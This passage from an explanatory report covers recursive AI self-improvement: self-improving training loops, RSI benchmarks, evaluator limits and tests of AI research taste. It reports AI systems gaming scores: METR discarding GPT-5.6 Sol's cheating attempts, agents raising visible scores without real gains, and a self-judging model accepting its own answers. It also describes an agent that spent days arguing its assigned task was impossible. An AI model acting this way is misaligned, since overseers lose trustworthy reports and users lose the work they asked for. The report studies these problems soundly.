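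H(*Q*) + D(*Q*‖*R*).

The first term measures the unpredictability of the first model's output, which the successor cannot change. The second measures how far the successor's probabilities differ from the first model's. It is zero only when the two are identical, so the best possible successor is an exact copy.

With limited samples, the copy is likely to be worse. Suppose a model gives an unusual answer once in a thousand attempts, and its successor learns only from the frequencies in a sample of a thousand answers. The unusual answer has a 37% chance of not appearing in the sample. If it doesn't appear, neither the successor nor any later generation will ever give it. In this simple model, a round of *N* samples removes on average a fraction 1/*N* of the remaining diversity.

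Researchers call this kind of decline over generations model collapse. Zhang and colleagues cite studies from 2024 in which successive models lost diversity as their own output entered the training data, and in which even a tiny share of such data could cause collapse. Zenil and colleagues explain that replacing old data with model output can cause collapse, whereas adding the output to the old data can prevent it. Outside data can correct a model even if their share shrinks towards zero. In one simple calculation, the share is 1/2 in the first round, 1/3 in the second, 1/4 in the third and so on, and the original error eventually disappears. If the shares are instead 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, half of the original error remains.

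Model collapse is therefore a danger of only some methods of training on machine-written data, but avoiding it does not guarantee improvement. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) reports preliminary experiments in which language models set problems for themselves and then learned to solve them. Improvement did not last unless the problems kept providing something new to learn, and using a larger model to set them could reduce what there was to learn.

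Zenil and colleagues also challenge a more ambitious claim, that language models approximate Solomonoff induction. This ideal prediction method considers every program that could have produced the data and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. No computer can carry it out exactly. To test the claim, they treated 26 versions of language models as predictors of digit sequences, with 177,591 simple programs as the reference class. They compared the models with a basic statistical method that ignores program length. A mixture of predictors that gave this method one-tenth of its weight could never fall more than 3.32 bits behind it. After 24 digits, the best language model was 4.5 bits behind on its worst sequence, the median model 36.5 and the worst 128.

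The result is evidence against the claim that training a model to predict text automatically produces ideal induction, but it is much weaker evidence about self-improvement. Over longer sequences, the gap between the three best models and the limit levelled off at 7 to 13 bits, as it would for a mixture that gave the basic method less weight. The models had at most 35 billion parameters and were tested only as predictors of digits. Zenil and colleagues say that leading developers now combine language models with symbolic methods, in systems such as Fable and Astra, and that this makes the systems better, though still limited, candidates for higher forms of induction. Good's argument requires a machine that designs machines better than people do, and people are not ideal predictors either.

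### What outside evidence changes

Zenil and colleagues also compared closed and open loops. They chose 48 hidden rules that each generated a sequence of zeros and ones. A program received the first eight digits of a sequence and then had 14 rounds to work out the rule. In the closed loop, it added its own prediction to its evidence in each round. In a second version, it received one true digit from a random position. In a third, it requested the digit on which its best hypotheses differed most.

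| Source of new evidence | Accuracy on later digits | Rules recovered exactly |
|---|---|---|
| The program's own predictions | 53.8% | 2.1% |
| A true digit from a random position | 99.0% | 87.5% |
| A true digit the program asked for | 100% | 100% |

In all three versions, the program's hypotheses agreed perfectly with the evidence it had accepted, so agreement could not show which loop was working. The contrast was expected because the open loops supplied parts of the right answer and the closed one supplied none. The comparison between the last two versions is more informative. The program needed an average of about seven rounds with random digits and about five when it chose the digits itself, so a learner that selects good experiments can learn faster from the same amount of evidence.

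A verifier helps in a different way, because it need not supply new facts about the world. A proof checker can reject a false proof however confident the model is, and the rules of the game determined who won each of AlphaZero's games. In both cases, a model can generate nearly all of its own training material and still improve, because its success is not determined by its own judgment. An experiment can also reveal facts that no amount of reasoning from the existing data would have shown.

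AI research is not a closed loop in this sense, because the system does not control the results of testing its proposals. When it proposes a new training method, someone can test it by measuring how well the resulting model predicts text it has never seen, though the measurement may be misleading, like the score with the time limit. Zenil and colleagues think open-ended work is harder, because a system that takes on new kinds of problem must also devise new tests, and may make them too easy.

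## How do today's self-improving programs work, and who sets their goals?

Developers have built many programs that improve AI systems by trying changes and measuring the results. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers on the subject from 2024 to 2026, about three-quarters of them from 2026. Some of these programs work for days without help, and one has produced research agents at least as good as the one its makers had spent two years designing. But people decided what each program should get better at, and there is little evidence so far that the improved versions are better at making further improvements.

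### One round of the loop

Most of these programs repeat the same few steps. A simple example is autoresearch, which Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, released in March 2026. An agent tries to improve the program that trains a small language model. Ji and Ding (2026), in *Rehearse*, describe the loop, one round of which runs as follows:

1. The agent proposes a change to the training program, for example to how fast the weights adjust.
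2. It runs one training job with the changed program.
3. It reads the score, which measures how well the resulting model predicts text that it did not train on.
4. If the score has improved, the agent keeps the change. Otherwise it restores the previous version.
5. The next round starts from whichever version survived.

In autoresearch, Karpathy chose the program for the agent to edit, the measure of success and the rule for keeping changes. The agent improves only a small model and stays the same itself, so this is AI improving other AI rather than self-improvement.

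The same loop works on ordinary software. The programmer Simon Willison describes how it improved benchmark results by 53% on a codebase that hundreds of contributors had been adjusting for 20 years. He thought this would have been impossible without the project's 974 unit tests, small automatic checks that each part of the code still works.

Gains tend to come quickly at first and then dwindle. Ji and Ding examined public logs from AutoSOTA, a system that starts from the code behind a leading research result and tries to beat that result. In the first two rounds, 70% of the changes helped, by an average of 3.6%. From the sixth round onwards, 43% helped, by an average of 0.3%. The agent proposing the changes did not itself improve, so the figures show how quickly gains shrink for a fixed improver. A better improver would have to overcome this growing difficulty.

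The loop can also keep a change because of luck, since training runs and tests give slightly different scores each time. Suppose an agent proposes 99 changes that make no difference, and the scores vary around the same true value with a standard deviation of one point. The best of the 99 will typically score about two and a half points above that value. The loop will keep it, and later rounds will build on it. Careful developers therefore retest the winner on tasks that weren't used to choose it.

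### What a program can change

A loop can revise many things besides a training program:

- **Outputs.** *AREX* (2026) describes an agent that searches for evidence and gives its answer a confidence score. It refines the answer, or starts again, until the score passes a preset threshold.
- **Memory.** Reflexion, from 2023, has a model write a note about each failure and gives it the note when a similar task comes up.
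- **Weights.** STaR, from 2022, has a model write out its reasoning on many problems, then trains it on the reasoning that led to correct answers.
- **Agent code.** The Darwin Gödel Machine has agents rewrite the software around a language model.
- **Training data.** Absolute Zero has a model invent reasoning problems for its own training and check the answers by running code.
- **The improver.** In *AEvo*, one agent proposes solutions, and a second studies the record of past attempts and edits the procedure that produces the proposals. It did 26% better, in relative terms, than the strongest evolutionary method in the comparison.

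Only some of these changes last. A better answer helps with only one task. Reflexion's notes carry over to other tasks, but Huxiu's *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026), a Chinese explainer on self-improving AI, points out that the model falls back to its old level if the notes are removed. Changes to weights and code persist, so later versions can build on them. Absolute Zero, which Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) include in their survey *What Improves, Who Drives It*, changes both data and weights because the model trains on problems it makes.

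A system can also work on another model's weights. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol post-trained a smaller model, Luna. People gave it instructions covering the training settings, the choice of chips, and how to launch and check the run. OpenAI researcher Kathy Shi said a team of senior researchers might previously have done this work.

### From better programs to better agents

Autoresearch keeps only its best version, so it can discard a change that scores badly now but may have led to a better design later. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, keeps an archive of many programs instead. A person supplies a starting program and an automatic scoring procedure. Language models write variants of programs in the archive, and the scores determine which variants the models build on next.

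AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a 1969 method needs. It also found faster code that cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by about 1%. Gemini models wrote the program variants that AlphaEvolve tested, so AI helped speed up the training of its own successors. People chose the problem, however, and a 1% saving is far too small to set off an intelligence explosion.

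The Darwin Gödel Machine, also from 2025, applies the idea of an archive to coding agents. It is partly named after Schmidhuber's Gödel machine but uses tests instead of proofs. In each round, the system picks an agent from the archive, and the agent edits its own code based on a record of its failures. The system then tests the new version on fixing bugs in real software. Over 80 rounds, the best score rose from 20% to 50%, although the language model inside the agents did not change.

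Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* that the test uses skill at software engineering as a stand-in for the ability to improve an agent's code. This assumption is reasonable because editing an agent is a kind of programming. A control run in which the original agent did all the editing improved less, which also counts in favour of the assumption.

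Srikanth and colleagues at Weco AI, a company that builds research agents, designed their system AIDE² for AI research. In its inner loop, a research agent edits code to raise a visible score on a set task, such as training a model to meet a target. After spending a fixed amount of money, the agent submits one solution, which a hidden test scores. In the outer loop, a second agent rewrites the research agent's code, and the system adopts the rewrite if the average hidden score across all tasks reaches a new high. The research agent never sees the hidden scores, and every version has the same budget, so no version can win just by spending more.

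In eight days, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites, and the system adopted seven. The average score rose from 0.703 to 0.778, passing the 0.749 scored by an agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years. Two other complete runs adopted two and four rewrites.

The original research agent always worked on its best solution so far. The final version switched among five broad strategies, and every five steps it reworked its best solution under a different strategy. It also stopped sending the language model a full history of its attempts, which made a typical request 7 to 50 times shorter and left money for more attempts. Some additions were useless. For example, a rule for avoiding solutions with lucky scores never changed which solution the agent submitted.

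The final agent equalled or beat the engineers' agent on four benchmarks that were not used in the selection. One of them involved improving a physics-based weather model, a kind of task the loop had never included. The agent had therefore learned something more general than how to do well on the selection tasks, although all the new tasks still consisted of editing code to raise a numerical score. The version from round 47 did better than the final one on two of the four benchmarks.

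AIDE² did not change the language models, and the outer agent was the one Weco's engineers had built. The research agent improved seven times over the eight days but never took over the job of making the improvements.

### Is the improved system a better improver?

The loop is recursive in the sense Good's argument requires only if the improved system is better than its predecessor at producing the next improvement. A rising score cannot show this. For example, an improver might raise a system's score from 40 to 50, and a revised improver might then raise it from 50 to 58. The second gain is smaller, but gains may be harder to make from 50 than from 40, so the revised improver could be better or worse than the original.

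Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, recommend a swap test, which can separate these possibilities:

1. Make two copies of the same starting system.
2. Give one copy to the old improver and the other to the new one, with the same budget.
3. Score both results on tasks that neither improver used to select its changes.
4. Repeat the comparison, because one run may be lucky.

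If the new improver consistently produces a better system than the old one does, it is a better improver. To show that the gains compound, the advantage must grow over a series of swap tests.

Few researchers have run this test. Chen, Zhu and Zheng read 114 studies collected by October 2026, including 90 that describe their systems as recursively self-improving. Of those 90, 60% tested the final system on tasks not used for selection, and 22% evaluated the results of at least two reruns of the whole loop. Twenty-six studies claimed a better improvement procedure, and 23 of them reported a relevant comparison, usually with a favourable result. Only four compared an earlier and a later improver from the same starting point with the same budget.

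Many of the other studies compared a run in which the improver could change with one in which it stayed fixed, as in the Darwin Gödel Machine's control run. This comparison can show that letting the improver change helps over a whole run. But the two runs soon have different systems to work on, so it cannot show how much of the advantage comes from a better improver. The audit therefore shows that these studies provide little evidence about whether their improvers got better.

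Srikanth and colleagues ran a version of the swap test that they call the ignition test. They put the research agent from round 47 in charge of the outer loop and compared it with the engineers' agent in the same role. Each agent had three runs of 50 rounds, starting from the same research agent. The average final scores were 0.780 for the self-improved agent and 0.782 for the engineers' agent. The self-improved agent got close to its final score in about 20 rounds and the engineers' agent in about 40, but they consider three runs too few to be conclusive. Both averages are close to the 0.778 that the original eight-day run reached, so the tasks may have left too little room for either agent to outscore the other.

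The surveys of 2026 reach similar conclusions. Liu and colleagues note that a system can keep producing better agents without changing how it updates them, so better agents alone do not prove that the system has become better at improving them. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI: A Survey* (Wen, 2026) finds that some systems have improved how they produce later updates, but only in limited settings, and that no study has yet established that any system's self-improvement reliably accelerates. The surveys cover only public work, and companies may know more than they have published.

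### What the RSI scores measure

Several benchmarks with "RSI" in their names measure skill at AI research, which recursive self-improvement would require, rather than recursive self-improvement itself. OpenAI published an RSI Index with its GPT-5.6 models in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), the index combines tests based on real research tasks, such as debugging research systems, speeding up training, running experiments and improving another model. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.9%, compared with 41.7% for GPT-5.5.

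The 57.9% does not mean that Sol is more than halfway to recursive self-improvement. Huxiu points out that OpenAI has not published the full set of tasks, their weights or the formula that combines them. A single number can also hide large differences. On one of the four self-improvement tests that OpenAI lists beside the index, called NanoGPT, Sol scored 9.69% and its cheaper sibling Terra 14.5%. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) judged that none of the models reached the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. (Vals AI's *Vals RSI Index* is a separate measure, which compares models' research on language models with published, human and frontier-model results.)

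Yi and Gosai's *Introducing RSI Bench* (2 December 2026) presented a newer benchmark with public rules and 45 tasks from AI research. Each task gives an agent a working solution to improve and up to 12 hours' worth of computing on one high-end chip. The score is the agent's improvement on a hidden test as a share of the largest improvement possible. For example, if the starting solution solves 11% of problems and the agent's solves 74%, the agent has gained 63 of a possible 89 percentage points and scores 71%.

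The best of 13 models, GPT-6.2 Astra, closed 29.7% of the gap on average. On tasks about pre-training, no model averaged more than 6.2%. Agents often stopped too early, tested the wrong ideas or looked for shortcuts. Yi and Gosai conclude that "Recursive self-improvement isn't here yet". The scores show that models remain weak at parts of the work, but it is hard to tell from them how far models are from recursive self-improvement, because a perfect result may be impossible on some tasks. The scores are also changing fast. GPT-6 Astra, released about a month before GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 24.9%.

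### The evaluator as a ceiling

All these loops depend on an evaluator, the procedure that determines which changes count as improvements. Chen, Wang and Qu argue that every such loop rests on a claim that some signal can substitute for human judgment. In autoresearch, for instance, the error on unseen text replaces a researcher's opinion of whether the new model is better. They rank these signals by strength, from formal verifiers, such as proof checkers, down to a model's assessment of its own work, and find that loops with the strongest signals have produced the strongest improvements.

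A self-improvement loop can stall when its evaluator can no longer detect improvements. If a program already passes all 100 tests in a suite, a better program will also score 100, so the loop can't select for the improvement. University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) describes this as a common limit on agents that edit their own code, and reports a new method intended to let them improve beyond it. Developers can also write harder tests or let the evaluator change along with the agents, but then a person or another program has to judge whether the new evaluator is better than the old one.

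Chen, Wang and Qu distinguish two kinds of self-improvement. In bounded self-refinement, a system improves against a fixed, external evaluator. In open-ended recursive self-improvement, the system has no such evaluator and also changes the criteria for improvement or the process that produces it. Nearly all the papers they surveyed describe the bounded kind.

An evaluator can also reward the wrong thing. Some systems have raised their scores without getting better at what the scores were supposed to measure, a problem that goes back at least to EURISKO, a 1981 program. Chen, Zhu and Zheng cite a study in which a model trained against itself and judged its own answers. The model accepted more and more of its answers, but their accuracy, which the researchers checked separately, did not change. In a robotics study they also cite, changes to a robot's skills repeatedly passed the tests, but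 the robot never completed the task it was supposed to learn.

Score gaming also interferes with measurement. METR (2026), an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, tried to estimate how long a task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete. After discarding the attempts in which the model had cheated, METR estimated 71 hours, with a range from 13 to 11,400 hours. It did not consider any of these figures robust. Using other evidence, it judged that Sol could not fully automate AI research and development.

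Self-improvement does not necessarily make gaming worse. Srikanth and colleagues tested their agents on a kind of programming that the loop had not included, and counted how often an agent improved the score it could see without a matching gain in real use. The rate fell from 55% for the first agent to 32% for the last, compared with 39% for the engineers' agent. They had not directly selected for less gaming, although hidden tests may have favoured agents that gamed less. The size of the fall is uncertain because there were only 38 test cases.

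A self-improving program can reach a very high level in a narrow field. AlphaZero became far better than any person at chess with only the rules of the game as its evaluator. AIDE² also shows that an agent's skills can carry over to tasks outside its evaluator. Good's argument requires more, because an evaluator for every intellectual activity would have to identify good work in fields that have no automatic test.

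### Who chooses the goal

People have to decide what is worth measuring before they can build a good evaluator for it, and Chen, Wang and Qu treat these as separate problems. A stronger verifier makes the chosen measurement more reliable, but it does not help people choose what to measure. In their classification of self-improving systems, Chen, Wang and Qu take the objective as given.

Newer agents have taken over much of the work that comes after this choice. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes agents built at Anthropic that propose ideas and run experiments on an open problem: how to train a strong model when only a weaker one can supervise it. People gave the agents this problem, and the agents outperform human researchers on it. *How Autoresearch Is Changing ML Research* (Jiang, 2026) recounts that another Weco agent, Aiden, was the top contributor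 to Parameter Golf, a hiring competition that OpenAI set and ran.

OpenAI divides the work in a similar way. In September 2026, the company announced that it had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), its staff still choose the direction of research and decide whether to expand, halt or release a system.

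Programs make many smaller choices within the goals they receive. AIDE²'s research agent decides which solution to submit, and an agent in RSI Bench can stop before its time runs out.

| System | Who chose the goal? | Who chose the measure? | Who chose the stopping point? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | The user, who poses the problem | The user, who supplies the scoring procedure | The user, who decides how long to run it |
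| Darwin Gödel Machine | Its designers, who wanted better coding agents | Its designers, who picked the software tests | Its designers, who set the number of rounds |
| Autoresearch | Karpathy, who wanted a model that predicts text better | Karpathy, who picked the error on unseen text | The person running it |
| AIDE² | Weco, which wanted a better research agent | Weco, which picked the tasks and hidden tests | Weco, which set the number of rewrites and the budget for each task |
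| AREX | The user, who asks the question | Its designers, who had the agent rate its own confidence | Its designers, who set the confidence threshold |
| Agents in RSI Bench | The researchers who wrote the tasks | The researchers who wrote the tasks | The agent, within a time limit that people set |

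## Can AI judge which research is worth doing?

People chose the goals for AlphaEvolve, AIDE² and the other self-improving programs. An AI system that could choose goals well would take over one of the last jobs people still do in AI research. Most tests of AI judgment have covered smaller decisions made after the goal is set, such as which experiment to run next and how to interpret the result. The best models now make these decisions about as well as experts when they can see a score for their work. They do much worse when they must also decide what would count as a good answer, and researchers have hardly begun to test whether they can choose the question.

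### Carrying out research and choosing its goals

In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* described how much of its AI development the company had handed to its Claude models. It separates carrying out research from choosing the goals, and compares the difference to the stages of an employee's career. New employees fix a broken button. With experience, they might be asked to find out why a network slows down under heavy load, and plan the investigation themselves. The most senior people decide what the team should build next quarter.

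Claude is already very good at the first kind of work. In May 2026 it wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. Anthropic also gives each new model a program that trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the program run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. The speed-up depends on how inefficient the original program was, so nobody should expect Claude to make a real training run 52 times faster. The comparison with earlier models and with people is still fair.

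Claude has also improved at open-ended problems. In May 2026, it succeeded on 76% of the most open-ended problems that Anthropic's engineers gave it, up 50 percentage points from six months earlier, although another Claude model judged which attempts had succeeded. In one case, a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude traced the crashes to an obscure debugging setting in about two hours, which would normally have taken an engineer two or three days. Even in these cases, an engineer had decided that the problem needed solving.

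Anthropic acknowledges that "large performance gaps persist" when Claude has to choose goals, in both engineering and research. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that the company's hiring managers increasingly look for autonomy and judgment rather than technical expertise and skill at implementation. This is only indirect evidence about what Claude can't do, since managers may want people with good judgment simply because employees now spend so much time supervising agents. By August 2026, interactive agents were working six hours for every hour that an employee worked.

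### What it means for Claude to "lead" research

A figure Anthropic released in September 2026 seems to contradict this. Claude "led" about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the figures. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report the share of this work done by AI.

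Anthropic says AI "led" a task if it did most of the work from a high-level instruction while people only supervised. This is AL4 on a scale devised by the research group Epoch AI, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without any human involvement. Claude could therefore lead a study of whether a change to the training data reduces errors, even if a researcher chose the question and checked on its progress from time to time. None of the work Anthropic measured had reached AL5. OpenAI's "research intern" also works on tasks that people have defined.

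Anthropic based the figure on about 15,000 tasks drawn from internal records and messages, which it sorted into 542 categories, some broader than others. One Claude model investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation. The ratings may therefore reflect any blind spots Claude has about its own work. The percentage also doesn't show how much each part of the work matters. For example, a decision to abandon a training method may take one meeting but determine what hundreds of agents do for the next month.

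Outsiders can't easily check such claims. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates how much AI is speeding up the company's research, but notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

### Choosing the next step

Anthropic has tested Claude's judgment on a small scale. It looked at sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a model had scored badly on a benchmark, and found 129 moments when the researcher took a detour before the work got back on track. It then gave various Claude models the session up to that moment and asked them what to do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the suggestion was better than what the researcher had done.

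The next step suggested by Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the researcher's 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview's won 64% of the time in April 2026. Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researchers had chosen badly, so these results don't show that Mythos Preview had better judgment than they did. In 127 moments when the researcher's next step was already strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. The real proportions of the two kinds of moment are unknown, but if a researcher's decisions were evenly divided between them, a model that won 64% of one and 20% of the other would win 42% overall.

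The judge also knew that the researcher's step had led to a detour, but nobody had tried the model's suggestion, which might have led to a worse one. These problems affect every model in much the same way, so they matter less when comparing models. The rise from 51% to 64% is fairly good evidence that Claude got better at planning the next step of an investigation, though with 129 cases, either figure could be off by several points. In every case, a researcher had already decided what to investigate.

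### An open problem with a score

Anthropic gave its agents more freedom in the weak-to-strong project, published in April 2026. The agents looked for ways to train a strong model under a weaker model's supervision. The weak model labels the training examples, making some mistakes, and the strong model learns from those labels. Ideally, the strong model would perform as well as if the labels had been correct. This problem will become more serious if AI systems surpass the people who check their work.

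The score measures how much of the possible improvement a method achieves:

share of the gap recovered = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is how well the weak supervisor does on its own, and the ceiling is how well the strong model does after training on correct answers. For example, if the floor were 60% and the ceiling 80%, a method that brought the strong model to 70% would recover half the gap.

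Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents recovered 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. They came up with hypotheses, designed all the experiments and shared their findings with one another. A group of agents can therefore work out their own approach to an open problem and get much further than two capable people did in a week. But the agents had about ten times as many working hours as the two people, assuming each person worked a 40-hour week, so the test doesn't show that an agent has better ideas per hour.

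However, people had chosen the problem and the scoring rule, and the rule let the agents check whether each idea had worked. The resulting method also did not transfer cleanly to the much larger models in Anthropic's products. Results from small experiments often disappear at a larger scale, and researchers need taste to tell which ones will last. The score was based on results from the small models, so it did not test for this taste.

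### Research questions without a score

Much AI research has no such score. Developers can test agents on it by submitting the agents' papers to a conference, but acceptance depends partly on luck. When NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences, had two committees review the same papers, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. A developer can also submit many papers and mention only those that are accepted.

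In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used a different method, which they call a shadow evaluation. They gave an agent the main research question from a strong paper that was not yet public, so the agent could not look up the answer. The original authors, who had spent months on the same question, then graded the agent's paper as if they were reviewing it for a conference.

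They did this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. The first was about whether a language model's "personality" can be broken down into traits and controlled by changing the model's weights. The second was about how to build a detector that warns when a model that makes predictions from tables of data has become less accurate because the data changed. The instructions described what a solution should achieve, but the agents had to choose the data and experiments and decide what evidence would be convincing.

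Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 in model credits, and separate computing credits. The agents did all the research engineering. They reviewed the literature, fixed problems with rented machines and ran hundreds of experiments. The authors thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. But they rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1.

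Kirgis and colleagues read through the agents' logs and found five recurring failures:

- The agents misjudged what good research requires. They tested ideas on small datasets that they had invented or picked by hand, and treated the results as substantial findings.
- They did not solve problems creatively. When reviews pointed out a flaw in the design, they narrowed their claims and added caveats instead of finding a better design.
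- They did not go back and start again. The agent working on the detector rejected six approaches in its first fourteen hours. It had more than four days left, but it spent them arguing that the kind of detector it had been asked for was impossible.
- They managed their resources badly. Both agents used less than half of their credits for the model, and one declared its paper finished seven hours before the deadline.
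- They lost track of their instructions. For example, the agent studying personality was supposed to spend up to two days exploring ideas but settled on a method after five hours, and both papers were over the page limit.

Viet Nguyen, one of the authors who graded the work, called the detector paper's main argument "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". A few failed attempts do not show that success is impossible. The error was in judgment rather than engineering, and running the same weak tests more often would not have corrected it.

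Two papers are too few to show how often agents fail at open-ended research. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Some of the project's main researchers acknowledge that they were already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. The agents fell short of what a conference would accept, but nobody gave a human researcher the same question and six days to answer it, and a person might have fallen short too. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that more time would have helped, because the agents left so much of their budget unused and the graders objected mainly to the agents' choices.

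Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detector test with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the company's own agent software, Codex, in case the original software had held Opus 4.8 back. The new agent improved on the first by finding a real dataset in which the data had changed naturally. But it used up its $3,000 budget in just over two days, spending most of it on trying out hypotheses and leaving too little to test its best candidate properly. It also made no novel contribution. The researchers planned to repeat the evaluation on more papers and with newer models, including Anthropic's Opus 5 and Fable 5.

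### TasteVal

A test published two months later seems to support the opposite conclusion. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) divide research taste into picking interesting problems, designing experiments and interpreting the results. Their benchmark measures the last two skills on eight new AI research tasks, such as choosing pre-training data or training a model to resist malicious prompts.

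Ordinary tests of AI research also reward skill at programming. To separate the two, Jaffe and Sherburn split the work between two agents:

1. The model being tested acts as the researcher. It reads the task and describes an experiment in words.
2. A coding agent, which is the same for every model, writes the code, runs the experiment on one high-end chip and reports the result and a score.
3. The researcher interprets the report and designs the next experiment.
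4. This continues until the experiments have used 40 hours on the chip or five days have passed.

The 24 human experts had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They worked with the same coding agent and had the same limits, but they could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard.

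The main measure is how much computing a researcher needs to reach a given score. If the best expert used 40 hours of computing to reach a score that a model reached with 20, the model was twice as efficient. On average, Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Its attempts cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's. The efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with about every 14 months before that.

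Efficiency is only part of good research. Ignoring computing use, the quality of the models' final results relative to the experts' has doubled about every 14.6 months since 2023, with no sign of speeding up. The models also have some worrying research habits. The best experts first measured how much the score varied by chance, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1, another Claude model, rarely repeated an experiment to see whether it would get the same result.

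Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for original ideas. They used an AI model to sort 540 of the models' final solutions by whether they followed an existing recipe, combined known methods, substantially modified one, or added something entirely new. None added anything entirely new, but neither did any of the experts' solutions. About 20% followed a recipe, 72% combined known methods and 8% modified one. The lack of original ideas may therefore not reflect a missing ability. Such ideas may be unnecessary for doing well on tasks of this kind, or too risky to try with 40 hours of computing.

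### Why the results differ

The shadow evaluations and TasteVal differ in several ways.

| | Shadow evaluations | TasteVal |
|---|---|---|
| **Models** | Opus 4.8, with one repeat using GPT-5.6 Sol | 20 models, of which Opus 5.5 did best |
| **Task** | Answer a research question in a paper fit for a leading conference | Get the best possible score on a set problem |
| **Who or what judges the result** | The authors of the original paper | An automatic test |
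| **What people fixed in advance** | The question and what a solution should achieve | The question, the main data and the measure of success |
| **Feedback during the work** | Reviews by AI systems, which sometimes disagreed | A reliable score, usually within ten minutes of submitting a solution |
| **Human standard** | Work that took months | The best attempt by experts with the same limits |

Most of the difference must come from the tests rather than from Opus 5.5 being a newer and better model than Opus 4.8. Jaffe and Sherburn also tested Opus 4.8 on TasteVal, and it was 0.84 times as efficient as the best human attempts. The confidence interval is wide (0.45 to 1.78), but this is roughly expert level. The same model, with somewhat different software and settings, had both its papers rejected in the shadow evaluations.

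The score probably explains much of it. In a further experiment with four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn told the models that a hidden test would score their solutions, but not how it worked. Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither fall is statistically significant. The comparison is also unfair to the models, because the experts could see their scores. Still, both models lost about half of their efficiency when they had to work out for themselves what counted as success.

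Both models responded by making their own tests. Opus 5.0 often looked for public data similar to what it thought the hidden test would contain. Opus 4.5 mostly held out some of its training data, but results on that data often predicted the hidden score poorly. The agents in the shadow evaluations made a similar mistake when they tested their hypotheses on unsuitable data. If an agent tries a good idea on a bad dataset, it may get a negative result and drop the idea. In TasteVal the data and the score are already sound, so an agent is much less likely to make this mistake.

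A hidden score still gives every solution a definite value. The shadow evaluations were more demanding, because the agents had to produce a result that an expert would find new, important and convincing. The human standard was also higher, since the authors in the shadow evaluations had spent months on their papers, while TasteVal compares a model with what an expert can do in a few days.

Neither test required a model to choose the question. TASTE, a benchmark that Anthropic released in August 2026, comes closer. It is unrelated to TasteVal and contains 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals written by Claude. Experienced researchers discussed the proposals and decided which one in each pair was better. Fable 5 agreed with them 60% of the time, while Anthropic estimates that other human researchers would agree 77% of the time. Random guessing would average 50%, and on 92 pairs it would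 do at least as well as Fable 5 about 4% of the time. The result is weak evidence that Fable 5 can judge proposals at all, and fairly good evidence that it judges them less well than human researchers.

However, TASTE measures agreement with researchers, not whether the research would have been worth doing. A model would score lower for preferring a proposal that the researchers had wrongly dismissed. Someone would have to carry out both projects to find out which judgment was right.

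### Is taste just another skill?

Anthropic considers two views of what will happen next. On one view, research taste is a skill like any other, which AI systems will be bad at for a while and then become good at. People once doubted that language models could explain why a joke is funny or work out what someone else believes, and the models learned to do both. On the other view, more data and computing power may not produce the judgment that makes a great researcher. That judgment might require a new idea, such as a different kind of network.

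The results on designing experiments favour the first view. Models have improved quickly, and Jaffe and Sherburn point out that AI companies may not yet have trained them specifically for this. If so, the skill is a by-product of general progress. Models are also getting better at predicting how an experiment will turn out, which saves them from running it. The best ones have closed about half the gap in accuracy between guessing that the last score will repeat and the best prediction that random variation allows.

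The comparison with jokes applies less clearly to choosing problems. The web is full of jokes and explanations of them, and a reader can tell at once whether an explanation is right. But it may take years to find out whether a research question was worth asking, even in mathematics, where a proof checker can confirm the answer. Published papers also give a distorted picture of how researchers choose, because they describe the projects people pursued and rarely the ones they turned down.

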